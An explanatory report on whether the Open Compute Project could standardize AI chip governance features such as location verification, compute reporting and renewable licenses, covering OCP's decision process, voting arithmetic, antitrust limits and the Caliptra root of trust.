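# The Open Compute Project as a possible venue for AI chip governance requirements

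## The Open Compute Project and what an AI chip governance requirement would ask of it

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a nonprofit industry organization that publishes designs and specifications for data-center equipment, including servers, racks, power systems, network gear and, in recent years, security components for chips. Its specifications state what a conforming product must do, but following them is voluntary. They are influential because hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta that operate very large data-center fleets, help write them and then buy equipment that matches.

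Researchers in AI governance have proposed a different kind of function, a governance feature, for the chips in those data centers. It would let someone other than the owner, such as a government or a treaty partner, verify or limit where a chip is or how its owner uses it. No OCP specification is known to require one. Whether OCP could add governance features to its specifications, and what would then make anyone build them, depends first on what the organization does and what the features would need from a chip.

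Facebook launched the Open Compute Project (OCP) on April 7, 2011. According to OCP's history, Facebook's growth in 2009 had forced it to rethink its infrastructure while holding down cost and energy use, and a small team of engineers spent two years on a new data center. Facebook (2011) reported that the data center, in Prineville, Oregon, used 38 percent less energy to do the same work as its existing facilities and cost 24 percent less to build. Facebook released the specifications and mechanical drawings for the servers, power supplies, racks and battery cabinets, following the model of open-source software. Facebook's *Open Compute Project* (2021) lists the other founders as Andy Bechtolsheim, Goldman Sachs, Intel and Rackspace.

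The motive was commercial. Facebook's head of technical operations called infrastructure "the biggest capital expense of an online business", and a buyer that publishes its design can have several suppliers compete to build it. OCP's work has since spread well beyond servers. OCP's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) announced newly approved documents on direct-current power, energy storage, Ethernet links between AI chips, wider racks, and chiplets (small dies that a manufacturer combines into one processor).

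### How a voluntary specification changes a product

At the 2011 launch, Dell agreed to design and build servers to the OCP specification, and the distributor Synnex agreed to sell them. Neither was legally required to, but a large customer had published what it wanted. The same thing happened with AI equipment in October 2025, when Meta introduced a specification for a wider rack, Open Rack Wide, and AMD announced Helios, an AI rack that follows it. Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* presents Helios as a step toward interoperable hardware across the industry.

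That is Meta's account of its own specification, and racks are an easy case because buyer and seller both gain when the parts fit. The pressure on manufacturers to follow an OCP document is roughly proportional to the purchase orders that require it. A manufacturer whose customers do not care about a specification can ignore it, and a new specification does not change machines already in service.

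### What an ordinary server already checks

In an AI server, the processor, AI chip and network card each run firmware, which is low-level software stored on the part to start and control its hardware. If somebody in a warehouse between the factory and the data center replaced the AI chip's firmware with an altered version, that version could copy whatever data the chip handles, and security software running on the main processor might never detect it.

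Secure boot is the usual defense. The manufacturer creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key and uses it to sign firmware. It writes the public key, which can check signatures but not make them, into read-only memory on the chip. When the server powers on, the root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds its secret identity, checks the signature on the first code to run. The chip loads that code only if the signature is valid. The code then checks the next stage, and so on up to the operating system. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that designers should keep the root of trust small and simple because hardware flaws are hard to patch.

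Secure boot gives the server's operator no evidence of what happened. Attestation provides that evidence through a signed report from a device, stating its identity and the firmware it is running. The AI chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, signs it with its own private key, and sends the fingerprint and signature to a verifier, which might be the operator's management system or the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. A chip with the warehouse firmware would fail the comparison.

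Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot only requires a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation also needs a private key inside the chip that nobody can read, because anyone who obtained it could forge the chip's reports. All three governance features below need a key that the owner cannot tamper with, and two need one that the owner cannot read.

### Three governance features

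Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard reasons for putting oversight into hardware. Large training runs need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations is a measurable stand-in for the capability of the resulting AI system. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. Yet Ansari observes that the rules governments have written so far rely on figures that companies report about themselves.

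Export controls have a similar gap, since a seller cannot easily tell where a chip goes after delivery. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that relabel chips, ship them to China in batches of anywhere from a handful to 10,000, and disappear, while the United States agency responsible for enforcement has few resources to catch them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious argument that rival states will not accept limits on AI without proof that the other side is complying, and that no inspector exists whom all of them would trust. It argues that a tamper-proof device attached to the chip could verify compliance instead, without exposing anyone's models or data.

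*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineering behind location verification, reporting of computing use, and renewable licenses. The specification text given here for each mechanism is illustrative; OCP has published no such clauses.

**Location verification** means confirming that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. A clause might read: "The device shall sign each challenge from an approved landmark server with a private key unique to the device, and shall return the signed reply immediately." A landmark is a server at a known location that sends the chip an unpredictable number, checks the signature on the reply and measures the delay. The root of trust would sign the reply, and the network card in the chip's server would send it. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical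 fiber, so a reply that arrives over fiber 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent came from at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the chip's position to a region.

Internet routes are less direct than this, so many schemes estimate distance from typical delays. An owner could cheat such a scheme by renting a private fiber line, which would make the chip's replies faster than usual and the chip appear closer to a landmark than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest countering this with many landmarks and repeated measurements. Suspiciously slow replies are less of a problem, because a regulator can treat any chip not shown to be outside a restricted area as if it were inside one. Data centers that keep their machines off the Internet for security would need some other arrangement.

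**Reporting of computing use** would show a regulator how much work a chip has done. The clause could read, "The device shall keep a running count of its operations that no software can lower, and shall report that count on request, signed with its private key." A meter on the chip would keep the count, and the root of trust would sign it. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Signed counts would give its regulators a more reliable figure than the developer's own.

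Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but also the weakest against a hostile owner, since Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. He says on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Even with a perfect meter, the verifier would also have to know which chips worked together. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more, and an owner who reported the counts from only half of them would halve the apparent size of the run.

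**A renewable license** goes further because it can stop the chip. The requirement might read: "The device shall reduce its computing rate to a stated minimum when the allowance in its license runs out, until it receives a new license with a valid signature." A license check in the root of trust would enforce this through a throttling circuit, and a meter would track the allowance. The license is a digital file, unrelated to the export license that a government grants a seller. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the digital license would resist obvious frauds. The issuer signs each license, and the chip holds the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter, so the owner cannot forge one. Each license has a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. It also names a single device, so it cannot unlock other chips.

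Parts of this exist commercially. Intel sells some processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a license. Ansari reports a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads 10,000 small license-checking blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

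### The owner as the adversary

These clauses would require the example server's security mechanisms to withstand different attackers from the ones they are designed for now. The additions otherwise look modest, because the server already has a root of trust, signs reports, and refuses firmware with a bad signature.

Ordinary security features protect a server's owner from outsiders. The company that runs the server wants its root of trust to work, and if the attestation report shows altered firmware, the company pulls the machine and investigates. A governance feature has to withstand tampering by that same company. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different threat model, in which "the users themselves could be attackers". The company can work on the hardware for as long as it likes. It can open the chip's package, interfere with its power supply, and ruin several chips while learning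 how to defeat the feature.

An owner who extracts the private key from a smuggled chip can defeat location verification by loading the key into another device in a permitted country. That device will answer the landmarks correctly while the smuggled chip works elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protection of this key as the main security problem for remote location checks. The owner could defeat the other two features without breaking the cryptography, by corrupting the meter or bypassing the throttle.

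Petrie and colleagues propose a sealed enclosure around the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world. If sensors detect tampering, the device would erase its keys, and a stricter version would also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. They concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong goal and proposes the standard nuclear inspectors use, which is that tampering must leave evidence. That seems reasonable for a known data center that inspectors can visit, but it offers less protection against smuggling because nobody is there to check the seal.

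How well a feature must resist attack therefore depends on who owns the chip. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a three-step scale that runs from owners who spend little on attacks and fear discovery, through owners who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, to owners who do not care whether they are discovered. A hyperscaler with government contracts probably belongs near the low end of this scale, and a buyer of smuggled chips beyond the reach of American law probably belongs near the high end. Existing commercial security may be adequate for the hyperscaler, but Ruiloba Portilla warns that manufacturers do not typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

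This puts OCP in an odd position, because many of the companies that shape its specifications own AI chips. Location verification would burden them fairly little, since they mostly have no wish to move chips to forbidden places, and it could help them prove that they haven't. Reporting and licensing would give an outside party information about their business or control over it. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that regulators with too much information and control could hinder legitimate work or infringe personal freedoms. Chip makers also object. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of a pending United States bill on exported chips, quotes Nvidia's demand for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The bill's supporters reply that it does not require a kill switch, and the version they quote rules out requiring any mechanism that may hinder a chip's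 function, which would include a license that throttles the chip.

### Why the chip companies would need a common venue

If only one chip company adopted a license check, its competitors could win the customers who disliked it. Customers with something to hide would have the strongest reason to buy elsewhere. A shared requirement removes that advantage, at least among the companies that accept it.

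There are also technical reasons for a shared standard. Data centers combine chips and network equipment from different suppliers, each with its own management tools, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that regulators could adapt those tools to enforce limits across every combination. One mechanism they describe caps the number of chips that can work together. Every chip must authenticate its neighbors before exchanging data, so the chips need a common form of identity. Ruiloba Portilla finds no universal protocol for attestation today, so a verifier in a mixed data center must handle a separate method for each vendor. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) has called on NIST, the US standards agency, to work with industry and standard-setting bodies on AI hardware security standards that would "harmonize" features across companies.

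The argument for coordination is weaker for location verification than for the other requirements. A single company can run its own landmarks and check its own chips, and Nvidia sells so many of the AI chips that its participation alone would cover much of the market. Coordination matters more when a verifier has to add up work across many chips or compare reports from several chipmakers.

OCP already brings these competitors together. Arm took a seat on its board alongside AMD and Nvidia, according to Awad's *Arm Sets the Standard for Open, Converged AI Data Centers*. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, a shared root of trust, at OCP. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source chip-design group, lists sessions on device identity and attestation for OCP's October 2026 summit, with speakers from those four companies as well as Intel and Marvell.

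Web and preprint searches turned up no published proposal that names OCP as the venue for governance features. Writers on the subject mostly use OCP's work as a source of technical components. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues recommend Caliptra as one possible basis for their guarantee processor, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites an OCP paper on secure boot.

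Ruiloba Portilla comes closest, with a survey that covers 84 standards from 19 organizations and rates all four of the OCP documents in it as highly relevant to verifying AI hardware. The survey was a student project that used AI tools to find and rate the standards, with a human check, so the ratings are a rough guide. He calls the standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's communication protocols, "a natural venue" for joining attestation, secure data channels and activity logs into one system. The IETF would suit the exchange between a chip and a landmark server, but a meter or a throttle is a circuit inside the chip, much closer to the hardware that OCP's members already specify together.

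## Who decides in the Open Compute Project, and how a specification is approved

OCP's board of directors approves major new areas of work, and its Steering Committee votes on individual specifications. Almost everyone on either body works for a company that makes, sells or buys data-center equipment. A paid staff, the OCP Foundation, runs the organization and appoints some of the volunteers who lead its technical work.

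The Open Compute Project (OCP)'s *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024) sets out most of the rules, and OCP's *Tiered Membership Requirements and Benefits Policy* (2024) covers fees and voting rights. OCP's bylaws override both documents where they conflict.

### The board of directors

In October 2025 AMD, Arm and Nvidia joined the Open Compute Project (OCP) board, which already had directors from Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Adds AMD, ARM, NVIDIA to Board* (2025). Andy Bechtolsheim, one of OCP's founders, also has a seat. An older OCP roster lists him as an individual member and includes OCP's chief executive.

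Board seats seem to belong to companies more than to people. Converge Digest's *OCP Welcomes New Board Members from Meta, Microsoft and Intel* reported that when Zaid Kahn of Microsoft finished his two-year term as chair, another Microsoft executive took his seat and David Ramku of Meta became chair. A company without a seat can put forward one candidate for the Advisory Board, which Open Compute Project's *OCP Advisory Board Application* describes as "a vetting process for new directors". AMD, Arm and Nvidia each spent two years on the Advisory Board before getting board seats. OCP planned to invite its more than 500 corporate members to apply for the places they left.

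In May 2020, before the Advisory Board existed, the Open Compute Project (2020) announced that Google had become an Executive Member and would hold a seat on the board. Executive Members are one of two membership classes in the bylaws, and the membership policy does not explain how a company becomes one.

No government agency or public-interest group sits on the board. Neither the operating policy nor the membership policy reserves a seat for one.

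### What membership costs and confers

Every member also chooses a tier, which determines its fee and votes. The table combines the membership policy with the Open Compute Project's *Membership Levels & Overview*.

| Tier | Annual fee | Votes in Steering Committee elections | Limit on leadership posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | On request | 0 | One post |
| Community | $5,000 | 0 | One post |
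| Silver | $25,000 | 1 | 15 percent |
| Gold | $40,000 | 2 | 20 percent |
| Platinum | $50,000 | 3 | 25 percent |

The leadership posts are project lead, Steering Committee member, board director and head of a regional community. Members at every tier can vote for project leads, but a Silver, Gold or Platinum member may hold no more than the percentage of those votes set for its tier.

Any hyperscaler or large chip company can easily afford these fees, and so can have the maximum number of votes. A public-interest group could join too, because the membership policy doesn't limit the tiers to companies. For $25,000 a year, it would get one vote in Steering Committee elections, while each Platinum member gets three. It would have trouble winning a seat, because a candidate needs direct experience in OCP projects and the support of a project's community.

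### The Steering Committee, and what "consensus" means

OCP divides its technical work into projects, which are standing groups for subjects such as servers, storage, networking and security. Under the operating policy, each top-level project elects one representative to the Steering Committee for two years, and the OCP Foundation selects three co-chairs.

The Open Compute Project's *Steering Committee Agenda & Notes* (2025), from the September 4 meeting, lists 12 project representatives. Google, Meta and Microsoft employed two each, and Intel, AMD, Arm, Nvidia, Samsung and Nokia employed one each. The two co-chairs on the list came from Intel and Meta. No representative came from a government, a public-interest group or a company that mainly assembles servers, such as Dell, Quanta or Foxconn.

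This list seems to conflict with the membership policy, which allows an organization only one seat at a time on each "individual governing body", because three companies had two project seats each. OCP may not count the Steering Committee as a governing body, or it may not enforce the limit strictly. In either case, a few large buyers have held half the project seats despite the limit.

Under OCP's operating policy, each project's community chooses its representative "by consensus", but the policy's glossary does not define the word. In many standards organizations, consensus means that nobody with an important interest still objects. OCP's membership policy, which takes precedence over the operating policy, instead gives each member one, two or three votes in the same elections. Consensus here therefore probably means a weighted election, or general agreement when only one candidate is running.

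The committee approves OCP specifications by majority vote, so one can pass despite a company's strong objection. Whether this process meets the federal test for a consensus standards body matters for the Chip Security Act, discussed later.

### From first idea to publication

Marvell, which designs data-center chips, and Microsoft and Oracle, which run large cloud services, began this process in October 2026. Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group* contains their announcement of a group to standardize a hardware security module (HSM) that fits inside each server. An HSM is a tamper-resistant component that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so software never handles the keys.

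Most data centers now keep such modules in separate machines on the network, or manage keys in software. The companies point out that keys must then cross the network or sit in less protected memory. Their design would put the key store in the server and let it prove the integrity of the server's workload to "any relying party". The design would meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules.

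**Forming a group.** The companies placed their working group under OCP's security work. OCP's operating policy has projects, sub-projects and workstreams, but no level called a "working group". The nearest match is a workstream, a small effort aimed at one goal or document. A workstream needs approval from the project's leadership and the OCP Foundation's staff. Only a new top-level project needs the board's approval.

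**Submitting an abstract.** The Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute* sets out the steps that follow. The companies submit a short abstract, and the project leads decide whether to accept it, so the leads can stop a proposal before anyone has written a draft. The project's community elects these volunteer leads, again "by consensus".

**Signing the license.** Contributors keep their patents and copyrights but agree to let others use and modify the contributed material without a fee. Under OCP's preferred agreement, companies writing a specification together accept identical terms at the start and sign a final agreement after the Steering Committee approves the result. Nobody can make a company sign, so if one refuses and the draft depends on its patent, the others may have to design around that patent.

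A *base specification* sets out general requirements, a *design specification* adds a more detailed design for a particular use, and a *product specification* has enough detail for a manufacturer to build from. OCP's operating policy compares them to plans for housing. The base specification fixes the size of the living quarters and the position of the doors, the design specification chooses between a house and a condominium, and the product specification covers the plumbing and wiring. OCP introduced a new structure for specifications after its staff listed the faults of the old process. According to *Evolving OCP Contribution Process*, one fault was that hardware documents contained so much intellectual property from the start that companies might hesitate to take part.

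The contributors present their draft to the project group and respond to its comments. The group does not formally vote. The project leads and the project's representative on the Steering Committee decide whether the draft is ready for the full committee, and either the leads or the representative can hold it back.

The HSM group shows that contributors can have close ties to their reviewers. The Security project's representative worked for Google in September 2025, but an undated Open Compute Project roster lists Microsoft, one of the group's founders, in that seat. The published approval steps do not require representatives to recuse themselves from reviewing their employer's proposals.

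The Steering Committee meets monthly. Its September 2025 agenda allotted about 15 minutes for the presentation of each of five contributions, including two firmware projects from AMD and a server from Meta. Members could also examine the documents online. A majority of the project representatives must then vote in favor. Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which together employed five of the 12 representatives, were among five companies behind one of that day's proposals.

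**Publishing.** A 30-day "opt-out period" follows the vote, which contributors can waive. *How to Contribute* does not explain what a company may opt out of, though the phrase suggests withdrawing from a license commitment. OCP's staff then publish the specification in a public database.

The HSM group planned to release a first draft around OCP's October 2026 summit and version 1.0 later. The Steering Committee does not need to approve a first draft, but it must approve version 1.0 before OCP can publish it as an approved specification.

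Once OCP has approved a specification, a manufacturer can apply for product recognition. "OCP Inspired" products comply fully with an approved specification of any level. "OCP Accepted" products must comply with a design or product specification, and the manufacturer must have contributed the design files. Both must meet at least four of OCP's five principles, which are efficiency, openness, impact, scale and sustainability. The labels help buyers find conforming equipment, but a company can sell equipment without them.

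OCP also publishes "requirements documents", which, despite their name, contain best practices and recommended guidelines. Under the operating policy, project leads, one Steering Committee representative and the OCP Foundation can approve them. *How to Contribute* adds a two-week Steering Committee review for documents in general, but no majority vote. A requirements document on location verification would be quicker to publish than a specification but would have less authority.

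### A location-verification requirement on the same path

Suppose a cloud company and a startup selling location-checking software proposed the clause from the previous section, in which a chip signs a challenge from an approved landmark server and replies immediately. No company is known to have made such a proposal at OCP.

Proponents of an export-control feature would probably take it to the Security project, where they would need only the leads and the staff to accept a workstream. A new top-level project would need the board's approval and would have to meet four of OCP's five principles. Sustainability must be one of the four, and it is an awkward fit for an export-control feature.

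The leads would want to know who was asking for the feature. Under the operating policy, "market requirements" drive base specifications, but demand for location verification comes mainly from governments. The proposers could reply that some cloud customers want proof that their data stays in a particular country, and operators want to find stolen equipment. These are real commercial uses, but designing for them would change what the companies wrote in the specification.

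The most important word in the clause may be "approved". If a government or an independent body approved the landmark servers, the chip's reply would be evidence about its owner. An owner who chose the landmarks could use the same circuit as an inventory system and leave out any chips moved to a forbidden country. "Shall" would matter nearly as much, since changing it to "may" would let a manufacturer omit the function and still conform.

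*Chip vendors* would have the most work to do. They would have to keep a private key secure from the chip's owner, write the firmware and maintain it for years. They might also lose foreign customers who feared that the United States would later demand more control. Nvidia has already objected publicly to anything resembling a kill switch. In return, vendors would work to one design instead of a different request from each large buyer, and their competitors would face the same cost. A vendor that already had a similar function would gain most if the specification matched its product. OCP's Chinese members would have a particular reason to object, because the feature's main purpose would be to keep advanced chips out of China.

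The cost is lower for *hyperscalers*, whose main concerns would be secrecy and reliability. A hyperscaler might not want an outside server to contact its chips, especially in a data center kept off the Internet for security. It would also want to be sure that a failed location check could not shut down a customer's work. Drafters could meet both concerns by letting the operator run the landmarks, but that would remove most of the feature's value to a government.

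*Server makers* sit between the two. They would need to provide a path from the chip's root of trust to the network card and test it in each server model. A common specification would spare them a separate design for every chip vendor, but a server maker could lose sales to resellers who did not want the machines traced. Server makers could comment on the draft and vote for project leads, but they had no Steering Committee representative in September 2025.

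With the 12 project representatives listed that month, the specification would have needed seven votes. Google, Meta and Microsoft together had six, enough to block it but one short of passing it. The five representatives from Intel, AMD, Arm, Nvidia and Samsung could not have blocked it if everyone else had voted in favor. Co-chairs also have a vote under the operating policy, but counting the two from Intel and Meta does not change either result.

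This arithmetic is a rough guide. Representatives are responsible for the health of their projects and might not vote with their employers, and a company can have interests on both sides, as Google does because it designs its own AI chips. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the chip companies would need allies to stop a specification that the large buyers wanted.

Even after approval, most products would still lack the feature, because a manufacturer could seek OCP recognition for a server that followed other specifications and ignored this one. The proposers would do better to add the clause to a specification that buyers already use. They would then need help from the companies that wrote it, since the operating policy assigns revisions to the original contributors. As a rule of thumb, the policy also limits a revision to changing a quarter of the document.

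### Arguments for using OCP

The best reason to use OCP is that a government agency writing the clause alone would probably get details wrong, such as how quickly a chip must reply, where the key should be stored and what should happen when the network fails. OCP's members know these details for their own equipment, and the buyers among them know what they would pay for.

They have also worked together on security before. One of the September 2025 proposals was LOCK, a specification for protecting the keys that encrypt data on storage drives. Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, which compete to sell drives, wrote it with Google and Microsoft, which buy them. The HSM group similarly combines one supplier with two cloud operators, and it is building to a government security standard without being ordered to. Marvell lists regulatory compliance among the reasons customers would want the module. A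 future government rule on chip location could give buyers a similar reason to ask for a standard design.

Companies' agreement on LOCK and the HSM is weak evidence that they would also agree on location verification. LOCK and the HSM protect the data of the companies that buy them, or of those companies' customers, while location verification would give somebody else information about the buyer.

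OCP's reach is another advantage. The organization pays the market research firm IDC for an annual forecast. IDC now expects spending on OCP-recognized equipment to reach about $800 billion in 2029, up from the $295 billion it forecast for that year a year earlier. Open Compute Project's *IDC erhöht Prognose für die im OCP erfassten Infrastrukturausgaben bis 2029* (2026), the German version of the press release, adds that by 2030 such equipment would account for about 51 percent of spending in the categories studied, and that organizations outside OCP also use its designs. OCP has an interest in a high forecast, but servers are the largest category in it, and systems with graphics processors, the usual AI chips, account for much of the growth. A feature that became standard in this equipment would reach a large share of new data centers.

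OCP's documents are also public, so a regulator or an independent researcher could read a location-verification specification and look for loopholes. Under *Governance* (2023), an earlier version of OCP's rules, nonmembers could join project calls, and OCP published recordings. But the current policy acknowledges that companies developing a design specification may hold some discussions outside OCP under nondisclosure agreements, so a reader might see that the final text says "may" rather than "must" without learning which company asked for that wording.

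### Arguments against using OCP

The most obvious objection to using OCP is that its members have commercial interests. Under its code of conduct, participants are not supposed to use the organization for "personal or commercial interests", but companies pay engineers to attend because the resulting specifications help their businesses. These companies could delay or weaken a governance feature without voting against it, by asking for more study, making the clause optional or leaving the landmarks under the owner's control.

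A defender of OCP could answer that self-interest also gets its specifications built. This is persuasive for location verification, which would burden the hyperscalers little and could help them show compliance with export rules. It is much less persuasive for reporting computing use or for renewable licenses, which would intrude on the hyperscalers' own work. On the September 2025 list, three hyperscalers had enough votes to block both. Location verification is the only one of the three governance features with a reasonable chance of passing through OCP without government pressure.

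A more serious problem is that adoption is optional. Chen and Chen report in *Arm, AMD, and Nvidia join OCP board as AWS remains absent* that Amazon's cloud division did not take part in the 2025 summit. They also repeat an industry rumor that the division forbids its employees from joining OCP activities because it uses its own designs. The rumor may be wrong, but any company is free to stay away. Buyers who intend to smuggle chips are also unlikely to put location verification in their purchase orders.

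Large orders could partly make up for this. If Microsoft and Google required the feature, a chipmaker would probably build the circuit into every chip of that model, because making two versions is expensive. But the chipmaker could leave the circuit switched off in chips for other buyers, which are the chips an export-control agency most wants to trace.

Antitrust law limits how far OCP's members can go to solve the adoption problem themselves. American courts generally accept technical standards that competitors write together, if the benefits outweigh any harm to competition. An agreement among competitors to boycott certain products is much harder to defend. Google, Meta and Microsoft could each require location verification, but a joint promise to refuse any chip without it would carry far more legal risk.

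How members vote can also create liability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to join a private standards association and vote against allowing plastic conduit. The US Supreme Court held that the manufacturers were not immune from antitrust law. Chip companies that recruited voters for an OCP election to keep out a startup's location technology could face a similar lawsuit, as could companies that wrote a specification to favor one vendor's patented method.

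An open process with public documents reduces these risks, and OCP already has much of that. It is less clear which antitrust rules its members follow. *OCP Policies* lists nine active documents, on topics such as trademarks, privacy and inclusive terminology, and none is an antitrust policy by title. The bylaws or membership agreement may contain such rules.

A law requiring location verification would remove much of the antitrust difficulty, because each chipmaker would be complying with the law without needing an agreement with its competitors. OCP could then concentrate on the technical details. Without such a law, adoption of a specification would depend on large buyers separately deciding to ask for it. The Caliptra root of trust, which has its own voting body, has spread this way.

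## Caliptra: a shared root of trust that large buyers ask for

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block of circuitry and firmware that chipmakers build into their processors, AI chips, network cards and storage drives. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought it to OCP in 2022, and Google and Microsoft are also among the largest buyers of the chips it is meant for. Caliptra already gives a chip a secret key and signs reports with it, which is much of what location verification needs from the hardware. It may also be OCP's best example of customers making a voluntary specification hard for suppliers to refuse, although the public evidence for this is limited.

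### From competing requests to a common design

Before Caliptra, large cloud companies and server makers put the root of trust in a separate chip on each server. Somebody with physical access can attach a device to the wires between that chip and the processor and interfere with the signals. A root of trust inside the processor is much harder to reach. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Microsoft and Google wanted different versions of such a built-in root of trust, both in the chips they designed and in those they bought. AMD received these requests and tried to get its partners to agree on one design, and Nvidia joined later.

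The companies publicly explained Caliptra mainly in terms of confidential computing, which lets cloud customers keep data private even from the cloud company's own staff. According to the Open Compute Project announcement, confidential computing required each chip to prove it was trustworthy, and existing roots of trust had inconsistent security properties. OCP released version 0.5 of Caliptra for comment at its San Jose summit on October 18, 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware*, 2022). That December, CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced that Caliptra had become one of its projects.

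Version 1.0 of the specification followed in March 2024. Version 2.0, released in July 2025, added a larger subsystem that can manage the startup of the whole chip and digital signatures intended to withstand quantum computers. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced version 2.1, which adds a quantum-resistant way to exchange keys. Contributors are now working on version 2.2.

It is harder to establish how many working chips contain Caliptra. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, offers version 1.0 as an option and has demonstrated it with two generations of AMD server processors. TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay?* lists version 2.0 among the security components of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, based on a 2025 Microsoft talk. The 2.0 specification was new then, so Microsoft may have been describing its design more than its installed machines.

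The version 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server processors. It lists none for Nvidia, although Nvidia helped write the document and makes many of the AI chips that most concern export-control agencies.

### How a chip proves what it is running

The identity of an AI chip with Caliptra built in begins at the factory with a random 512-bit number. The factory burns an encrypted copy of this number into fuses, which are microscopic one-time switches in the silicon, and Caliptra's circuitry contains the key to decrypt it. The chipmaker also signs a certificate stating that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine product.

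When the chip powers on, it goes through four steps.

1. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the number, derives the chip's permanent private key from it, and erases the decrypted copy.
2. Caliptra derives a second key from the same secret and any random data that the owner has burned into a separate set of fuses. An owner who adds this data on delivery gains some protection against anyone who copied the factory secret in transit.
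3. Code in read-only memory checks the signatures on Caliptra's own firmware and takes a fingerprint of the first part. It mixes that fingerprint with the previous secret to make a new secret, from which it derives another key. The first part of the firmware then does the same for the second.
4. The rest of the AI chip's firmware starts in stages. Before each new stage runs, the chip stores its fingerprint in Caliptra.

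The mixing in step 3 has roughly this form:

new secret = HMAC(old secret, fingerprint of the next firmware)

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without knowing the secret. Different firmware gets a different secret and therefore a different key, so an altered version cannot sign reports as the approved one. Each key also signs a certificate for the next, forming a chain that leads back to the chipmaker.

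A verifier can now request a report from the chip by sending it a random number. Caliptra signs the number with a key whose certificate contains the stored fingerprints. The verifier checks every certificate in the chain, starting with the chipmaker's, and compares the fingerprints with those of approved firmware. It also checks that the reply contains the number it just sent, since otherwise somebody could have replayed an old report.

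The certificates also show whether somebody has unlocked the chip's debugging functions, which can expose its internal data. Caliptra erases its working secrets before allowing debugging access. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter and starts in less than 200 milliseconds, so it adds very little area or startup time to a large AI chip.

Data centers often update firmware without restarting the machine, and Caliptra records these updates too. Suppose a chip goes from version A to version B, which has a known flaw, and then to version C. A report on the current firmware would show only C. Caliptra therefore keeps a running fingerprint that combines each new version with all the earlier ones, and B's code cannot remove B from it. A regulator might use the same method to detect that an owner had briefly loaded forbidden firmware. But the record covers only the time since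 the chip last powered on, so the owner could clear it by turning the machine off and on again.

### What the vendor and the owner each authorize

The chip's vendor signs every version of Caliptra's firmware, and the owner adds its own signature to the versions it accepts. Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft hardware security engineer quoted by SemiAnalysis, explained that the manufacturer makes sure only authentic code can run, and the owner chooses which authentic code may run on its machines. Google, for example, could withhold its signature from an AMD update until its engineers had tested it.

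The vendor has firmer control than the owner. Fuses in every finished chip contain a fingerprint of the vendor's public keys, and the chip will not start Caliptra firmware that fails the check against those keys. Storing a fingerprint of the owner's key in the fuses is optional. Without one, Caliptra uses the owner key that comes with the firmware and records it in a certificate, so a remote verifier can still see whose key approved the code. Caliptra can also reject outdated firmware, even if its signatures are valid, by comparing its security version number with a counter in the fuses.

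Governments do not sign firmware in this arrangement. If location verification arrived as a firmware update, the owner of an existing chip could decline to sign it. A vendor would have more power over new chips, because it could include the function from the start and never sign a version without it. The vendor could also use the version counter to stop owners from going back to older firmware, unless the chip had that protection switched off.

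Caliptra's designers also want owners to rely as little as possible on the chip's permanent factory key. An owner can create a new identity for the chip when it arrives, and a later buyer does not have to depend on that identity. This is useful for honest resale, but an export-control agency would want one identity to follow a chip through every sale. The permanent key and the manufacturer's serial number would still make that possible.

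Current work gives owners still more control over device identity. CHIPS Alliance lists an October 2026 summit session where engineers from Google and AMD will present a specification for installing an operator's or cloud customer's own certificates on a device. The procedure ties each new key to the chip's existing identity and firmware report. A government agency could in principle issue certificates the same way, but the owner would have to cooperate.

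### Who controls the design

OCP publishes major revisions of the specification and the CHIPS Alliance maintains the code, according to the CHIPS Alliance's project page, *Caliptra*. The project is open in most respects. Anyone can attend its meetings, contribute after signing a license agreement, or build the design into a chip without paying a fee.

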